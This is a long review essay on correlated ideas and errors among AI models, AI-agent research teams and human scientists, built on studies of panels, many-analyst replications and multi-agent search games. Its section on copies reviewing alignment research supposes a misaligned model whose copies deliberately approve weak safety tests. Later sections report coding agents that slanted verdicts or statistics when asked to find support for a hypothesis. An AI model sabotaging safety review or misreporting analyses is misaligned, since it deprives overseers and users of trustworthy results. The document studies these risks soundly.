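Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, used computers to analyze what researchers had written about the causes of ulcers in the ten years before Palmer's paper. They found that the field had already abandoned the bacterial explanation, so Palmer's paper can't have been the main reason. They conclude that the case doesn't illustrate the harm of sharing too much information, and they suspect that other historical examples of that harm will be hard to find.

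This objection is convincing. The ulcer case is still an example of premature consensus, because the profession dropped the correct explanation too early, and Šešelja and Straßer argue that bacteria still deserved investigation in the 1950s. But the case is no longer evidence that sharing results was to blame. Publication counts can show when interest faded, but we can learn less from them about why. One possible reason is that treatments aimed at acid did relieve ulcers, which made the acid explanation seem right even though the ulcers often came back.

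The usual history also fits the bandit model poorly because it generally attributes Palmer's result to a fault in the method, a stain that showed these bacteria badly, rather than to bad luck. A more isolated community using the same stain would have repeated the mistake many times, much like copies that all rely on one faulty scoring program. Someone would have needed a different stain to find the bacteria.

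### Findings that share authors and methods

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims about how a drug or other chemical affects the activity of a gene, such as the claim that benzo(a)pyrene, a chemical found in smoke, reduces the activity of the gene SLC22A3. They compared these claims with the results of a large program that exposes human cells to thousands of substances and measures the genes' responses by one standard procedure.

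Of about 64,000 published findings on these claims, 93% supported the claim in question. The standard measurements agreed with the claims much less closely. Claims from a single paper matched the measurements 19% more often than chance would predict, and claims from several papers matched them 45.5% more often.

Repeated support was therefore some evidence for a claim, but how strong depended on where the support came from. Danchev and colleagues separately examined 2,493 claims with at least two published findings. Claims were less likely to replicate if they came from centralized communities, where the same authors contribute to many of the papers and the papers use similar methods. They were more likely to replicate if independent teams had reached them by different methods. One would expect this if people who work together make correlated errors.

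The advantage of this design is that the communities had no influence over the standard measurements, so a community couldn't look reliable just because its members agreed with each other. However, nobody assigned researchers to centralized or independent groups. Centralized communities may form around genes that are harder to study, or around tissues that behave differently from the cells used in the program. Either would make their claims match the measurements less often for reasons unrelated to centralization.

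The study is also mainly about variety in errors. Its findings give no reason to think that a community of independent teams with different methods would do badly if it shared every result immediately. A population of copies lacks that independence and variety. Ten copies that confirm a result with the same code resemble a community in which one author wrote all ten papers.

### AI tools and the range of topics

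Many human scientists now use similar AI tools, which makes them somewhat like a population of copies. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines what has happened to these scientists' careers and to science as a whole. The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. A language model identified the papers that had used AI, from early machine learning to recent generative systems.

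Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Across scientists as a group, though, AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied and a 22% reduction in how much scientists engaged with one another's work. Hao and colleagues explain that AI-assisted research moves toward areas with plenty of data, where it automates established work and rarely opens new fields.

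The move toward data-rich topics resembles the problem in Kitcher's model, where chemists each choose the method with the best prospects and nobody works on the other one. A scientist who moves to a data-rich topic gains papers and citations, but everyone is worse off when other topics are neglected. The move also fits Messeri and Crockett's warning that scientists may favor questions that suit their AI tools.

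The career figures almost certainly overstate what AI does for a scientist. Early adopters may already be more ambitious, better funded or in larger teams, and they would probably have published more anyway. AI also may not have caused the narrowing, because topics that attract money accumulate data and might have drawn in more researchers even without AI.

A narrower range of topics isn't necessarily worse for science. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, a shared AI adviser reduced variety in some communities, but those communities still ended up with better approaches. To judge whether the 4.63% narrowing did any harm, we would need to know what the neglected topics would have produced.

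For most of the period the papers cover, scientists chose the research questions themselves and used AI for tasks such as classifying images and predicting measurements. The narrowing therefore probably has more to do with which problems the tools work on than with what the tools suggest. AI agents that choose their own questions could narrow research in both ways, because they would also favor problems with plenty of data and might keep proposing the same ideas.

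## Measurements of how alike the ideas and errors of AI models are

In 2024, Si and colleagues had a language model generate thousands of research ideas and found few distinct ones among them. Later studies compared many models and found that models from different companies often have similar ideas and make the same mistakes, although estimates of their similarity depend heavily on the measure used.

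### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 requests from real chatbot users. Each request, such as writing a motto for a web page, had many possible good answers. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 language models, and each model answered each one 50 times. A program then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

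Jiang and colleagues compared AI models' answers to the same requests. When a model answered a request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little variety.

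Random pairs are a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, so a score of 0.7 does not indicate repetition. The answers in the original study do show some repetition, since pairs of them scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The river metaphor also appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined and in 81% of answers from 15 other models, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

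We don't know how varied people's answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Embedding similarity also depends on wording. In an example from *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), two people both suggested eating more fruit, in different words, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. Because people vary their wording more than models do, embeddings can exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are.

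### Hypotheses from twelve models

Bisht and colleagues ran a similar test on scientific hypotheses. They gave 12 models from four companies about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and asked for hypotheses that would extend each paper. For the materials science papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models. For the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

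They also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. In biology the numbers were 2.6 and 3.1. A team that replaced ten copies of one model with ten different models would gain less than one extra distinct hypothesis per paper. However, all ten hypotheses had to extend the same paper, which limits how different they could be. Ten human scientists might also have produced fewer than ten distinct hypotheses.

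### How training on human preferences narrows answers

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If this works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

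old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model proposes a familiar approach 60% of the time and an unusual one 40% of the time. Raters like both, but slightly prefer the familiar one, so its reward is 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the familiar approach rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the model now proposes it 92% of the time. A small average preference can therefore remove most of the variety, even if a large minority of raters preferred the unusual approach.

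Errors in the reward model can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that people considered about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training amplifies the difference.

Deng and colleagues think that the loss of variety begins before preference training. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so people start looking for ideas in different places. A model learns from everyone's text at once, and every new session draws on the same mixture. They tried to restore the differences by giving each session the background of an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. The sessions then differed more from each other, but the ideas within each session became more repetitive. Telling the model to write short titles first and revise them until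 they differed reduced that repetition. With both instructions, GPT-4o produced more varied ideas for fitness products than people did.

This suggests that much of the missing variety is still in the model and that instructions can bring it out. Schaeffer and colleagues had less success when they reworded their requests for metaphors. Telling models to avoid the obvious answer made the most common idea less dominant, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

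### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to find one that can check another independently.

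*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, an even higher figure. At least one of 15 models was right on 98% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

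### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose n reviewers score a paper, each reviewer's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The error of their average score then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent reviewers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

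If the errors of 100 reviewers have a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.5, the group is equivalent to about two independent reviewers. If r is 0.1, it is equivalent to about nine. Adding more reviewers never raises this effective number above 1/r.

| Reviewers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

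Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that a hundred people had also labeled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

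*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) applied this formula to 32 models on the same kind of task and still got about two effective votes. By measures of how well the panel reproduced the range of opinions among people, the same 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people. The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is for. It also doesn't reflect a bias that is the same on every paper. If all the reviewers score every paper one point too high, r can be zero even though their average is one point too high.

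*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more encouraging about agreement. Four models agreed on a wrong answer for only about 2% of 198 science problems, always because they shared a convention or assumption. On one chemistry problem, all four gave the energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. Kohli's unanimous errors make up about 3% of all the items, so the two results are closer than they first appear. But someone with a unanimous verdict needs to know how often such verdicts are wrong, which in Kohli's test was one time in eleven.

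### Copies that review each other's alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some of this work has an outside test, such as the hidden answers used to score the methods of Anthropic's nine agents, but some has none. For example, an agent might propose a way to detect whether a model is hiding its goals. Nobody has a reliable list of such models, and models that researchers train to hide their goals may behave differently from models that come to do so by themselves. If copies of the agent review the proposal, their agreement may be the only evidence that it works.

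Suppose that 50 of 100 such proposals are flawed. The copies approve all the sound proposals and catch 40 of the flawed ones, but they miss the other ten because those rest on an assumption that all the copies share. They therefore approve 60 proposals, ten of them flawed, whether there are two reviewers or ten thousand.

Shared errors can also make copies of a model reject good work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. A population of copies might similarly reject an approach because it departs from an assumption they all make. They would then never test the approach, and would reach consensus prematurely even if no experiment had misled them.

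Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is between different models judging short sentences. The correlation between copies of one model reviewing research is unknown, but probably higher. A laboratory could estimate it by planting known flaws in proposals and counting how often the copies miss the same ones, although this would only cover the kinds of flaw that people already know about. The method could also fail if the model had acquired a goal its developers don't want, because its copies might catch every planted flaw and still approve weak safety tests on purpose.

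### The argument for many different models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), Singer and Garzino Demo argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of different AI agents than from one extremely capable model. Their argument has five main steps:

- Hard problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and there is no reliable way to tell in advance which these are.
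- Every model searches in its own way, so even a very capable one will get stuck on some of them.
- A model with a different design or training may be able to continue where another gets stuck.
- A diverse group therefore searches more widely, keeps rival hypotheses alive for longer, and can have some members take risks while others check the results.
- These benefits don't depend on the members being human, and AI agents avoid much of the friction and delay that disagreement causes among people.

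The claim about wider search relies partly on Hong and Page's theorem, which assumes that some solver can always improve on any solution that isn't the best one. The claim about keeping hypotheses under consideration relies partly on the usual account of ulcer research, which later work has undermined. AI agents avoid personal friction, but working on an inferior approach still uses computing time that could have gone to a better one.

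The benefit of using different models depends on whether one would continue where another gets stuck. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three sources of difference between agents, and the evidence for them varies.

The easiest way to make copies of a model give more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. But Jiang and colleagues got repetitive answers even with fairly random sampling, and Deng and colleagues found that a higher temperature didn't close the gap in variety between GPT-4o and people.

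With assigned perspectives, one copy of a model might be told to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. Singer and Garzino Demo expect this to bring real benefits without a second model, but they warn that a model told to criticize its own work still has the same gaps in its knowledge. Deng and colleagues' results with personas show that instructions can make a model's ideas more varied, but instructions can't fill those gaps.

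The third source is the underlying model. Singer and Garzino Demo expect models with different training data or architectures to have the least correlated errors. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 when they judged pairs of answers, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Kohli's results are similar, with correlations of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across families. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which were less accurate on this test. So a weaker model may be a more independent reviewer than another company's best model.

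Independence alone isn't enough, since a reviewer who guesses at random is perfectly independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* notes that the panels with the most independent evidence don't always vote most accurately. But Li and colleagues found that changing a panel's members can sometimes increase both independence and accuracy. Replacing at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate models raised the effective size by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and those they added ranked fifteenth or lower.

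These results suggest that using one model from each leading company won't provide independent opinions. Singer and Garzino Demo have larger differences in mind, such as a model trained mainly on biology papers or one that combines a neural network with formal logic, so the results don't refute them. Whether such models would be good enough at research to be useful is mostly untested.

### What agreement to expect anyway

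Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, with independent errors among questions of the same difficulty. Each model is wrong on 40% of questions overall. Both are wrong on 25%, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent across the whole test. Their errors have a correlation of 0.375, almost as high as Kohli's figure, entirely because some questions are harder than others.

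Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, with a baseline that accounts for the difficulty of each question. (Garg worked on both studies.) The excess correlation was much smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs of models. In the larger dataset, however, the models still formed clusters that seemed to match their developers, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture.

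The baseline depends on how hard each question is for AI models, which can only be estimated from how many of them get it wrong. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when it is most complete. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared to have no excess correlation, which emerged only as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline is flexible enough to make the models look independent. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds when the baseline, models or questions change.

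Kohli adjusted for difficulty, which he measured by how much the human raters disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained between 7% and about a third of the panel's shortfall, depending on the dataset and how finely he divided the items. But items that people find easy may be hard for models, so the adjustment could miss some of the difficulty.

The cause of shared errors hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel. Nobody knows in advance which papers are hard, so reviewers who all fail on hard papers mislead as badly as reviewers who all learned the same mistake. But the cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because bringing in a different model mainly corrects mistakes that come from shared training.

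### Models that learn from each other's output

Later models may train on the reports that today's agents write. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested the effects of repeating such training. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models then generated new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round. After each of ten rounds, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted genuine text.

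A single model with all the data was best for only the first two or three rounds, then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over the ten rounds. Sixteen models started badly because each had little data, but they improved as they learned from each other's output. With a larger model and more text, the single model deteriorated faster, and sixteen models had the best average. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with genuine text in each round helped the single model most, but hardly changed the best number of models.

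Text that is useless for training the model that wrote it can still improve a model trained on different data. This gives some support to Singer and Garzino Demo's view that differences between models are useful, and shows that copies can acquire such differences through further training. However, Hodel and West note that splitting the data also helps simply because each model in a larger group trains on less of the generated text, so poor text does it less damage. Their models were also thousands of times smaller than current ones, and predicting Wikipedia text is very different from choosing what to investigate.

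## AI and human researchers compared on the same problem

Many measurements of how alike AI models are lack a human comparison group. Two studies each gave people and AI systems the same research problem, and their results seem to conflict. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis et al., 2026) found that human researchers' theories varied far more than those of AI models. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi et al., 2026) found that AI agents tried at least as many methods as human teams did. One might have expected the reverse, because the first study used models from seven developers and the second used copies of only two.

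### Predicting which papers discuss inequality

Li and colleagues asked what predicts whether an academic paper mentions racial or gender inequality in its title or abstract. They described 13 features of a paper, such as its field, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them. Each contributor chose the five features they expected to best predict mentions of racial inequality, said whether each made a mention more or less likely, and wrote a short theory explaining why. Each contributor then chose three pairs of features whose effects they expected to depend on each other, and did the same for gender inequality. Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by fitting statistical models to tens of thousands of papers.

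The contributors were 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI models. Only six of the doctoral students had published on inequality. Some of the 25 were the same model at different settings, so the AI group was less varied than its size suggests. Each model worked in a separate conversation without web access.

A contributor earned a fifth of a point for each correct feature with the right direction and lost a fifth for each correct feature with the wrong direction. A perfect answer scored 1, and random guesses would average 0. The average person scored 0.411 on racial inequality, or about two of the five features. Scoring for pairs worked the same way, with thirds instead of fifths. Li and colleagues pooled a group's answers by averaging them, so a feature chosen by half the group got half the weight. They then measured, on the same scale, how closely the average matched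 the correct answer.

| Task | Average person | Average AI model | People pooled | AI models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did clearly better than people on race pairs, slightly better on single gender features, and about the same on the other two tasks. Pooling helped people more on single features, but only the difference between 0.584 and 0.475 was statistically significant. Li and colleagues had not planned the pooling analyses in advance, so one significant result in four comparisons is weak evidence that a human crowd predicts better than a crowd of models. The evidence that people's predictions vary more than the models'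 is much stronger, because they varied more on all four tasks, by 86% on average.

### How much a group gains from pooling

Suppose two people each find two of the five correct features and make three wrong guesses, and their lists don't overlap. Each scores 0.4, but their average scores 0.57, because the measure penalizes many weak errors less than a few confident ones. If their lists were identical, the average would still score 0.4.

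The definitions of the scores imply a simple formula:

pooled score = average individual score / √(average similarity)

Similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with nothing in common. The average covers every pairing of contributors, including each contributor with themselves. On single race features, the average similarity was 0.50 for people and 0.77 for models, which gives the pooled scores of 0.584 and 0.475.

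The human group was also almost three times as large, which could have explained its advantage. To check, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew human and model groups of equal size, from 2 to 25 members, and the humans still led on single features. The formula approximates scores for groups of any size on the race task.

| Group size | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
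| 25 | 0.58 | 0.475 |
| Unlimited | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Five models already provide most of the benefit that any number of similar models could, though copies that all gave the same answer would provide none.

Pooling varied answers doesn't help if the individuals do no better than chance. People disagreed a great deal about the gender pairs, but their average score was about zero. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. Many contributors correctly thought that the combination of a social science field and a high share of female authors mattered, but every one of them, human or AI, got the direction wrong on the gender task, as did 82% on the race task.

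Some of the gain also comes from the scoring. Each contributor had to give full weight to exactly five features, while a pooled answer could spread its weight across all thirteen. A single model allowed to spread its weight the same way might recover part of the gain alone.

### Theories before and after the evidence

The gap in variety between humans and AIs was even larger for their written explanations than for their predictions. Two human explanations were on average about 2.2 times as far apart in meaning as two AI explanations. On each task, 92% to 100% of the AI explanations fell into one tight cluster, compared with 10% to 32% of the human ones. These figures rely on embeddings, which can exaggerate human variety by picking up differences in wording. However, the predictions also showed a gap, and they were lists of features with no wording to vary.

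Li and colleagues then showed everyone the correct answers and invited them to revise their theories. The human theories became about 12% more alike, though they stayed far more varied than the AI ones. The AI models changed their explanations 42% more than people did, but those explanations stayed as similar to one another as before. People revised more when their predictions had been worse, whereas the models revised about as much whether they had been right or wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may write a new explanation from everything in its prompt instead of correcting its old one. The AI explanations grew by almost a fifth, so some of the change may be added detail.

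Two professors and GPT-5.5 rated the theories without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI-written ones. These were more than twice as long as the human ones and contained more causal steps. Theories with more causal steps got higher ratings, but the predictions that accompanied them were no more accurate. A population of agents that picks theories by reviewers' ratings could therefore settle on an elaborate theory when a simpler one predicts just as well.

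### Twenty runs each of two agents

Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. The human teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents 20 times each, Anthropic's Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex on GPT-5.5. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and gave a verdict, with no memory of any other run.

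A specification is one complete set of an analyst's choices, such as which countries to include, whether to count all foreign-born residents or only recent arrivals, and which statistical method to use. The 20 Claude Code runs produced 1,058 estimates from different specifications or repeated checks, the 20 Codex runs produced 359, and 20 randomly chosen human teams had produced 342.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams in variety of methods and that Claude Code exceeded them. The Codex result holds for the number of specifications but not for how different they were. The typical share of choices that two specifications had in common was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both Claude Code and the human teams.

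The agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most of the policies. In all three groups, the margin of error usually included zero, so there was no clear effect. Claude Code used a wider range of methods than the human teams, but its estimates were in some ways less varied. Of its estimates, 4% were significantly positive, compared with 19% for the human teams. Nobody knows the true effect, and the human teams disagreed about it, so the similarity between the agents' estimates and the human ones doesn't prove that the agents were accurate.

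### Many methods within one run

A large total number of specifications can come from twenty agents that each try a different set of methods, or from twenty that each work through the same fifty. The second group would be thorough, but running one agent would reveal nearly as much as running all twenty. Measuring the overlap between pairs of specifications doesn't distinguish these cases, because two runs that tried the same fifty methods would also yield many dissimilar pairs.

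All 20 plans from Claude Code's runs compared alternative sources of immigration figures, and 18 proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time. None of the sampled human plans mentioned either check. However, only half of the runs used the same 13 countries as an earlier published study, so copies with identical instructions made some different choices.

Of 174 coded choices, 32 appeared in the human teams' specifications but in neither agent's. These included adding Hungary, Latvia or Poland to the sample. The agents might never have made these choices even if they had produced more specifications, and it is hard to say whether the choices would have mattered.

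*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) compares copies of one model with different models more clearly. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, questions about ten years of stock-market trading, following the design of an earlier study of 164 human teams. The agents disagreed for many of the same reasons as people, but their methods varied less. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one kind of statistic, and all 50 Opus agents used another.

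Such preferences can decide the result. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell by about 5%. The Claude agents split 90 to 60 between the two measures. When Gao and Xiao ran 35 Codex agents as a check, 34 counted shares. A population of only Codex agents would have agreed almost unanimously that volume had fallen, without properly testing the other measure.

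Mixing Sonnet and Opus agents would not have reproduced the full range of methods the human teams used. All 150 Claude agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, and none used the method that 58% of the human teams chose. If each agent had even a 2% chance of choosing that method, there would have been a 95% chance that at least one would use it. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the instructions may have favored a trend line. If so, rewording them might lead some agents to use the other method, but running more agents with the same instructions probably wouldn't.

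### Agreement produced by an instruction

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested how the agents responded to pressure. In one version, the prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed many of their methods, but their estimates barely changed, and their verdicts changed no more than chance could explain.

In another version, the agents were told to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 under neutral instructions, though its estimates barely changed. The average share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in only 5 runs, up from 3.

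Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, compared with 8 under the slanted request. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Only 12 of the slanted plans lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 18 favorable verdicts came from runs that had one. Under neutral instructions, no run with a rule had supported the hypothesis. Strict rules also became rarer. Six neutral plans required a certain number of the separate estimates to be negative and significant, but only two slanted plans did.

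In these runs, Claude Code used many methods but still reached nearly unanimous verdicts, because every copy had received the same request. Someone who read only the conclusions might take agreement among 18 of 20 separate analyses as strong evidence. Comparing the verdicts with the estimates would reveal the problem, as would having a separate program apply a fixed rule to the estimates.

A fixed rule works only if the estimates are sound. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets and found that separate runs often reached opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis. The rate of support for a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told it was implausible and agents strongly encouraged to find support for it. On two of the datasets, the encouraged agents also reported stronger statistical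 evidence, because they searched for specifications that favored the hypothesis. An AI auditor rejected many of these analyses, but some of the difference remained among those it approved.

Like Alizadeh and colleagues, Bertran and colleagues found that suggesting an opinion has little effect compared with asking for support for it. Bertran's team used older models and different questions, so it is unclear why their agents distorted the statistics while Claude Code mostly distorted the conclusion. A laboratory can't assume that pressure won't distort its agents' estimates.

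### Why the two comparisons differ

Li and colleagues allowed each contributor one answer per task, so variety could appear only between contributors. Alizadeh and colleagues let each run try any number of specifications, so an agent able to list the standard options could try them all. An AI model that always gives the same answer when allowed only one could therefore look uniform in the first study and varied in the second.

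The two groups also produced different things. Li and colleagues' models proposed theories, which mostly offered similar explanations. The agents chose statistical methods, and they had many to choose from. An agent could try every method without considering a new explanation for the public's attitudes.

Which study is the better guide to a population of AI researchers probably depends on how long it takes to try an approach. Fitting one more statistical model takes seconds, so a single agent can try dozens. Training a large language model in a new way may take days, so each agent has to commit to a few ideas, much as Li and colleagues' contributors had to commit to five features. Similarity between agents then matters much more, because agents that choose the same few ideas leave the rest untried.

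The agents in both studies worked alone, so their similarities come from shared tendencies and instructions, not from reading each other's results. When Gao and Xiao later showed their agents the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement among agents using similar measures disappeared, largely through imitation.

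## Experiments on groups of AI agents that communicate

Gao and Xiao's agents saw other reports only after finishing their own, whereas agents in a research team read each other's results while still deciding what to try next. The simplest experiments on this kind of ongoing exchange use games first designed for people. In one of these games, Mason and Watts had 16 players search a hidden map for its highest payoff.

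### Sixteen copies on a hidden map

He and colleagues gave this game to 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The rules and the eight networks were the same as for people, so each agent saw the results of three neighbors. Payoffs ran from 0 to 100. The researchers told each agent that it was one member of a network and should earn as much as it could, but gave no advice on where to start.

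In 480 games, the agents chose the exact center of the map for 7,677 of their 7,680 first picks. The center is a reasonable choice for an agent searching alone, but sixteen agents who all choose it learn the payoff of only one square between them. On the hardest maps, about 5% of squares have payoffs of 80 or more. Sixteen random picks have a 56% chance of hitting at least one of these squares, compared with 5% for a single random pick.

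He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first round's instructions, asking each agent to choose its first square at random. This raised the average payoff per pick by 9.4 points. The gap was still 6.5 points in the last round, so the groups that started together never fully caught up. Groups with random starts found a payoff of at least 99 in 62% to 76% of games, depending on map difficulty, compared with 25% to 54% for groups without the extra sentence.

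The copies also followed the instruction fairly well. Their first picks were at least 42 squares apart on average, compared with about 52 for truly random picks. This supports the idea of having copies choose between methods at random, as in the example of the twenty copies.

The network mattered much less, with average payoffs differing by less than three points across all the networks. With random starts, the average payoff fell by about 1.4 points for each additional link in the average distance between agents, so compact networks did better, as they had with people. Without random starts, there was no clear difference between networks.

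A network can make a difference only if its members have different results to share. After all sixteen agents pick the center, each one knows the payoff there and its three neighbors report the same payoff, so having other neighbors would change nothing. The agents have nothing new to tell each other until their choices diverge. Random starts give them different results to share immediately, but within a few rounds most of the agents are searching the same region. By the final round, the network had no detectable effect on payoffs, even in the groups with random starts.

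The number of neighbors never varied, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would have done better with fewer neighbors or with a period of isolation.

### How the agents copied

He and his colleagues counted a pick as copying if it landed within three squares of a neighbor's previous pick. They also ran the game with two statistical search programs. Both estimate the payoff of every square and the uncertainty of that estimate, and favor squares that might have a very high payoff.

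| Players | Picks that copied | Average distance apart in the last round | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 10 squares | 0.69 |
| AI agents | 77% | 2–3 squares | 0.25 |
| AI agents with random starts | 86% | 2–3 squares | 0.42 |
| Statistical programs | 74–75% | 2–3 squares | 0.87–0.90 |

The AI agents copied more than people did and lost almost all their variety. The statistical programs also copied a lot and ended up just as close together, yet they found a payoff of at least 99 in 91% to 99% of games. Copying and eventual agreement were therefore not harmful in themselves. The programs did better because they searched more effectively before they agreed, as transient diversity requires.

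The last column suggests that the AI agents often copied a neighbor's position without much regard to how well it scored. But a player who stays on a high peak that the neighbors have also found counts as copying them, so part of the correlation between copying and success may arise because success leads to copying.

The statistical programs are well suited to smooth maps like these, so it isn't surprising that they won. He and colleagues also used only one model and one set of instructions. A more capable model might take into account where the other fifteen agents were likely to start. The researchers think gpt-oss-120b failed to do this, but it may just tend to pick midpoints.

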